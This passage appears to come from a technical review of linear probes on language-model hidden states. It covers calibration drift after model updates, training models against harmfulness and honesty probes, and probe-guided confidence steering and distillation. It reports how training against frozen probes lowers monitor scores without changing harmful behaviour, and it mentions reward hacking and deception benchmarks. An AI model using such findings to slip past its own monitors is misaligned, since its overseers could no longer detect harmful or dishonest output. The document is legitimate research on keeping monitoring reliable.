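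These shifts matter for probes that flag harmful requests because developers usually set a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that each probe would flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across 18 comparisons, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by at least half in another. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

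If the scores follow a normal curve whose width doesn't change, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations is enough to explain that rise. Shire and Kim found that they also had to allow for changes in the width. Using the mean and standard deviation of the new scores, they accounted for the change in the flagging rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 comparisons, and in 77% of the 22 where the rate had changed.

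Developers can correct the threshold without new labels if they have kept a set of prompts known to be harmless. They score these prompts with the updated model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the first group of comparisons, this brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

Restoring a probe's ranking of examples doesn't necessarily restore the false-alarm rate at its old threshold. Duan showed that a simple map from the tuned model's hidden states back to the original's, fitted without labels, could repair the AUROC of damaged probes. When Shire and Kim fitted such a map by ridge regression, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine cases in each of their three groups of tests.

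Correctness probes are harder to repair, because they have no equivalent of a stored set of harmless prompts. The tuned model may get a question wrong that the original model answered correctly, so the old labels may no longer apply. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. If the hidden states before the answer had stayed the same, a probe calibrated on the original model would still have predicted 39.7% on average, making it underconfident by 23 percentage points. An answer probe's labels remain valid, because the right option doesn't depend on what the model answers.

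The most direct evidence on error prediction comes from a concurrent study, described by Shire and Kim, of probes that predict the errors of a model that processes both images and text. It found that tuning mostly shifts the probes' scores by a common amount, which preserves their ranking but not their calibration. Recentring the scores on unlabelled inputs helps if the shift is the same for all inputs. But the study also showed that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can ensure calibration after every possible update.

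Even with labels, it can be hard to tell whether a change in scores comes from the model or the probe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fine-tuned a model to play each of 30 personas and tested truth probes on 14,400 statements. A probe fitted to the original model gave an average score of −0.89 on that model and −1.24 on the tuned ones. Probes fitted to the tuned models gave −1.32 on the original model and −1.61 on the tuned ones. Refitting the probe therefore lowered the score by 0.40 on average, slightly more than the 0.32 from tuning the model, although the paper reports that the probes' directions were stable. The averages don't show whether tuning made the models accept fewer statements or only shifted the scale.

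Anyone who tunes a model and wants to keep using a correctness probe should therefore grade a fresh sample of the tuned model's answers before trusting the existing probe's probabilities, just as they would for a new domain.

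## What happens when training acts on the hidden states or copies the probe

Ordinary tuning moves hidden states along a probe's weight vector w only as a by-product. If the training objective includes the probe's score, each update can push the hidden states directly along w, so a probe that still works after instruction tuning may fail under this training.

A developer might use a probe's score in training to change a model's behaviour, for example by penalising hidden states that the probe associates with harmful text. But the score could improve while the behaviour stays the same. A developer might also train a model to state confidence that matches a correctness probe's prediction. If that works, the probe may no longer predict correctness better than the model's stated confidence does.

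### Training against a probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tunes models with probe scores as the only alignment signal. It minimises

loss = L(probe) + β × L(KL),

where, for a single probe,

L(probe) = (1/n) Σ max(0, 1 + z(t)), summed over the n tokens of the model's own replies.

Here z(t) is the probe's score for token t, which for a linear probe is w·h(t) + b. A positive score means that the probe classifies the token as harmful or dishonest. The term max(0, 1 + z) is a hinge penalty. It is 2 for a score of +1, 1 for a score of 0, and 0 for any score of −1 or below, so it has no effect on tokens that the probe scores as clearly acceptable. If there are several probes, the loss sums their penalties.

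L(KL) measures how far the tuned model's token probabilities have moved from the original's on answers to harmless requests, and β sets its weight. This term helps the model keep its general abilities. Like the KL penalty in RLHF, it constrains only outputs, so the hidden states can still change.

Training can eliminate the hinge penalty by lowering all scores equally. For any token with a score above −1, the penalty's derivative with respect to the hidden state is w, whether or not the text is harmful. If harmful text scores +1 and harmless text scores −1, lowering every score by 2 reduces the penalty to zero. Harmful text still scores higher than harmless text, and the model may go on writing the same replies.

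The paper therefore compares frozen probes with probes updated after every training step. For harmlessness, each update runs 750 harmful and 750 harmless completions with fixed labels through the current model to get new hidden states. A shift that affects all text equally then has little effect on the probe's scores, because the updated bias cancels it.

### What changed in the models' behaviour

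The harmlessness experiments used two models that comply with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its refusal behaviour, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no moderation mechanism. With frozen probes, L(probe) fell to zero, but the average harmfulness of the replies stayed above 0.40 on a 0-to-1 scale. The hidden states for harmful and harmless text had moved together across the probe's fixed boundary, as in the example above.

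With continuously updated probes, the replies became much less harmful. Average performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following stayed close to the original model's. Fitting a new probe after each step worked about as well as updating the old one, so the method seems to work because the probe is kept current as the hidden states change.

Developers would not want some of the new behaviour. The models explicitly refused in at most 1% of replies at the selected checkpoints. They often reinterpreted a harmful request as harmless, or wrote something that looked like compliance but contained no usable instructions. Many replies were disrupted text, particularly from Mistral. The probe penalises harmful content but does not define a good reply, so incoherent text can also avoid the penalty.

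To improve honesty, the paper trained Qwen3-14B on prompts that instruct a model to deceive. It tested the trained model on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes, and the replies remained coherent. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the paper chose the training checkpoint by its MASK score. With only 100 prompts, each score has a margin of error of nearly 0.10.

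### What a newly fitted probe can still recover

The table gives the AUROC of the paper's new linear probes, which were fitted to the tuned models. The AUROC is measured on 250 held-out examples per class, at each model's best layer.

| Training | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3-14B, honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Against a frozen linear probe | 0.88 | 0.90 | – |
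| Against an updated linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Against 16 updated non-linear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

In every case, a refitted probe can still recover the information. Refitted probes reached almost the same AUROC whether training had used frozen or updated linear probes, although only the updated ones changed the models' behaviour much. A successful refit therefore shows that monitoring is still possible, but not whether training worked.

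The labelled examples behind these scores are also fixed texts that the tuned model did not write. A new probe trained on them tests whether the model still recognises harmful or dishonest text. We expect this ability to survive fairly easily, as Laubrock's probes for AI writing did when applied to the text's own tokens. On MASK, where the behaviour improved, probes trained on the deception data were already weak, with an AUROC of 0.73 before the model was trained against the linear probe and 0.72 afterwards.

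These experiments don't test calibrated predictions of correctness. The probes use a hinge loss, so their scores aren't probabilities. A similar experiment with a correctness probe would probably be harder to do well. If training rewarded a high predicted chance of being correct, the model could raise a frozen probe's logits equally for all answers without improving any of them. Updating the probe would also require new grading after each step because the model's answers would change, whereas the harmful and harmless completions keep their labels throughout.

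### Whether the original probe still works

A frozen probe can fail as a training signal because its weights stay fixed while the model's hidden states move. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate two ways in which training can respond to a probe's penalty. In simplified form, the gradient of the expected penalty is

E[ρ(z) ∇log π(text)] + E[ρ′(z) ∇z],

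where π(text) is the probability that the model writes a given text, and ρ converts the probe's score z into a penalty. The term with ∇log π makes the model less likely to write texts with a high penalty. The term with ∇z changes the score that the same text receives, which is how a score can improve without any change in behaviour.

Developers can drop the ∇z term by treating the score as a fixed number during each update. The model's hidden states will still drift as its weights change. To keep this drift from affecting the score, developers can run each text through a frozen copy of the original model and apply the probe to that copy's hidden states. The score then depends only on the text the tuned model writes.

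Fel and colleagues revisited the harmlessness task with reinforcement learning. Rewards from a fixed probe reading a frozen copy of the model produced less harmful models than rewards from continuously updated probes, at the same level of general ability, and did less damage to later monitoring. A fixed probe can therefore be a good training signal as long as the hidden states it reads are also fixed.

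Across the experiments, the original probe remained largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score. In an experiment on reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, passing the gradient through the score substantially degraded the original probe, even though the hacking decreased. A new linear probe fitted after this training recovered the information.

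Refitting doesn't always work, though. Fel and colleagues penalised an image classifier for relying on the background behind a bird. When they applied some of the most effective penalties at the last layer, the accuracy of both the original probe and a new non-linear one fell towards chance. Training had apparently removed the background information from that layer.

Some loss of probe performance is normal even when the training objective doesn't involve a probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The score of a probe fitted before training fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. An experiment that trains against a probe therefore needs a comparison model with similar training but no probe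 penalty. Without one, researchers may blame the penalty for damage that ordinary training would also have caused.

### Steering stated confidence towards a probe

Researchers can treat a probe's score as correct and change the model's output to match it, instead of trying to lower the score. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* does this without changing the model's weights. It studies 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

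The paper fits one ridge probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly, and another to predict the confidence it states when asked only for a rating. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance on test questions and the second up to 85%. The cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer. The paper concludes that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence along nearly unrelated directions, and that it is miscalibrated because it does not use information it contains.

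Orthogonal weights are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because two probes with orthogonal weights can still make identical predictions. This can happen when two entries of the hidden state always rise and fall together and each probe uses only a different one of them. The paper also found that ten-dimensional subspaces were about as far apart as random ones, but the same objection applies. Correlating the two probes' predictions across questions would be a more direct test.

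The result also depends on the method used to find the directions. When the paper used differences between average hidden states instead, the similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26. It fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution. The paper calls this "reasoning contamination", but the printed prompt asks for the confidence first, and the hidden states come from the end of the prompt, before the model has reasoned. Asking for both seems to be enough to cause the change.

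To correct the stated confidence, the paper first needs a way to control it. It asks each question with 11 different instructions that lead the model to express anything from low to high confidence. For each question, it subtracts the average hidden state of the low-confidence replies from that of the high-confidence replies, then averages these differences to get a steering vector v. As the model states its confidence, the method replaces each hidden state h at one layer with

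h + αv.

A positive α raises the stated confidence and a negative one lowers it. On mathematics problems, Mistral's average stated confidence was 23% at α = −0.75, 51% at −0.50, 65% without steering, and 99% at +0.75.

The accuracy probe's output, adjusted by isotonic regression on validation data, then sets the target confidence for each question. If the target is 51%, the method looks up the α that gives an average stated confidence of 51% on the validation questions, which is about −0.50. The table shows the results on mathematics.

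| Model | ECE, before / after steering | Brier score, before / after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 / 0.037 | 0.084 / 0.024 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 / 0.033 | 0.159 / 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 / 0.107 | 0.167 / 0.035 |

ECE fell by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6 according to the paper's own figures, although the paper gives the range as 4 to 7. The Brier scores look very low partly because they measure error against the success rate over 50 attempts, not against single answers.

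Steering clearly controls what the model states, but only the steered confidence benefited from labels. The comparison leaves out the probe's recalibrated predictions and the stated confidence after isotonic regression. Since the steered confidence copies the probe's prediction, with some added error from the lookup, there is no particular reason to expect it to be more accurate than the probe, and an application could display the probe's prediction instead.

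The method therefore still needs the probe, whose prediction sets α for each new question. The probe doesn't need refitting, because steering happens in a separate run that asks only for confidence and leaves the hidden states used for the accuracy prediction unchanged. The method takes substantial compute, since the final confidence is an average over 50 steered replies.

The steering vectors from the three pretrained models also worked on their instruction-tuned versions. This is evidence of persistence by transfer for the direction that controls stated confidence, not for the probe that predicts accuracy. The lookup from α to confidence would probably need refitting, since a small error in α could make a large difference. In the tuned Llama model, changing α from −0.25 to −0.50 lowered the average confidence from 86% to 39%.

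### Copying a later probe into an earlier one

Probes usually predict correctness better after the model has answered, but waiting for the answer takes time and computation. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* tries to get some of this benefit before the model answers. It first fits a post-solution probe, which reads the hidden state after the answer. It then fits a ridge regression on the pre-solution hidden state to predict the post-solution probe's output, by minimising

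Σ (ĉ − t)²,

where t is the post-solution probe's probability and ĉ is the earlier prediction.

Probabilities can be better training targets than labels because they are less noisy. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a certain kind of question correctly, the labels are a mix of 0s and 1s, while a good post-solution probe outputs close to 0.6 each time.

On factual questions, the distilled predictor had an ECE of 0.133, compared with 0.161 for an ordinary pre-solution probe and 0.104 for the post-solution probe. Its AUROC was also between theirs on factual questions, logic and mathematics, and it closed 53% to 72% of the gap in average AUROC. The paper reports lower figures for the same comparison, 32% to 66%, perhaps because it calculated the percentage for each model and then averaged them.

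The next table shows how ECE changed with the number of training examples, averaged over five open models and all three subjects. In the last two columns, the test questions come from a different dataset on the same subject.

| Predictor | 25 examples | 500 examples | 25, new dataset | 500, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-solution probe | 0.303 | 0.225 | 0.407 | 0.306 |
| Distilled predictor | 0.265 | 0.186 | 0.398 | 0.273 |
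| Post-solution probe | 0.245 | 0.167 | – | – |

The paper describes distillation as sample-efficient, but the comparison within a dataset is unequal. The distilled predictor learned from the outputs of a probe trained on the full training set, about 1,000 graded answers. With 25 examples, the pre-solution probe had seen 25 labels, while the distilled predictor benefited indirectly from all 1,000. Distillation reduces the computation needed to use the predictor, but it doesn't much reduce the number of answers that have to be graded.

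Part of the gain may also come from the type of regression. In a separate test with 600 training examples, the paper compared logistic and ridge regression. When both predictors used logistic regression, distillation hardly changed ECE on logic (0.228 against 0.231) and worsened it on factual questions (0.183 against 0.156) and mathematics (0.297 against 0.275). When each predictor used the regression that worked best for it, distillation lowered ECE in all three subjects.

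The absolute errors are also high. Every average ECE in the table is above 0.15, the most that always predicting 50% could give on these data. The paper found no consistent benefit from distillation when predictors were moved between subjects, such as from factual questions to mathematics.

This method copies one probe into another and leaves the language model unchanged. It can make the post-solution probe unnecessary in use, but it does not affect the confidence the model states.

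### Training a model to state the probe's score

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* trains a reasoning model to state a linear probe's score as its own confidence. It samples 20 answers per trivia question from the model, scores each with the probe, and replaces the model's stated confidence with the probe's score in the training text. In one example, the model answered, with 85% confidence, that York was the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe gave York a 66.5% chance of being right, so the training text states 66.

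The researchers keep only texts whose wording fits the new number and fine-tune the pretrained version of the model on 10,000 of them. They call this Probe-SD, for probe-guided self-distillation. A variant, Probe-SD-Q, uses the probe's average score over all answers to the same question.

The table compares results for Qwen3-14B. Every method except the raw stated confidence used labels from TriviaQA. The last column gives the average ECE over three other sets of factual questions.

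| Confidence | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, original model | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Stated, after isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.274 |
| Linear probe, original model | 0.015 | 0.056 |
| Fine-tuned on success rates | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Probe-SD-Q | 0.012 | 0.099 |

On TriviaQA, isotonic regression did as well as the probe, as the labels explanation predicts. On the other datasets, the probe did much better. The model answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 27% of the EntityQuestions ones, yet the probe's ECE on EntityQuestions was just 0.014. The probe must have detected most of the drop in accuracy from the hidden states, since its training labels reflected a much higher success rate. Calibration can evidently transfer between some sets of factual questions, although this probe's calibration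 failed on mathematics.

Fine-tuning removed most of the probe's advantage. On TriviaQA, Probe-SD-Q did about as well as the original probe. On the other datasets, it closed 91% of the gap in ECE, though its error was still nearly twice the probe's. In a separate multiple-choice experiment, the tuned model's stated confidence had a lower ECE than the original probe on both familiar questions (0.023 against 0.030) and harder ones with ten options (0.057 against 0.089).

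The probe's scores were better training targets than the model's measured success rates, even though the success rates were more accurate. The researchers suggest that a model can learn the probe's ranking more easily because it comes from the hidden states, whereas some differences in success rate can't be predicted from them. To test this, they gave the success-rate labels the same spread of values as the probe's scores, and ECE on the other datasets hardly changed. When they kept the probe's ranking but used the values of the success rates, ECE fell from 0.228 to 0.145, so most of the benefit came from how the probe ranked the training examples.

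A probe may still be unnecessary. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains the stated confidence directly on whether answers are right, using a form of the Brier score, much as calibration rewards do in reinforcement learning. On the three other datasets, it had a slightly higher ECE than Probe-SD-Q but a better Brier score (0.136 against 0.141) and AUROC (0.815 against 0.785). Its results come from a single run, so these small differences are uncertain. Probe-SD was more clearly ahead on consistency. Among replies that also gave a confidence during the reasoning, that confidence differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28% of replies with *ConfTuner* and 0.1% with Probe-SD.

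A model trained to copy a probe will also copy its mistakes. The probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* was good at identifying which questions the model could answer, but much worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.65 for Qwen. When the model chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options, the probe gave that option an average of 67%, and the tuned model's stated confidence also stayed high.

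The original probe needs further testing before it can be used to monitor the new model. The fine-tuning started from the pretrained version, while the probe was trained on the reasoning version, so the probe's weights may not fit the new hidden states. The new model's answers also need to be graded separately, because it got slightly more questions right.

To test whether the hidden states still contain more information than the output, a researcher would have to fit a new probe to the tuned model and compare it with that model's stated confidence, recalibrated on the same labels. Showing that the stated confidence matches the old probe isn't enough, because fine-tuning may also have changed what a probe can recover. If the new probe added nothing to the stated confidence on unseen questions, there would be little reason to keep running one.
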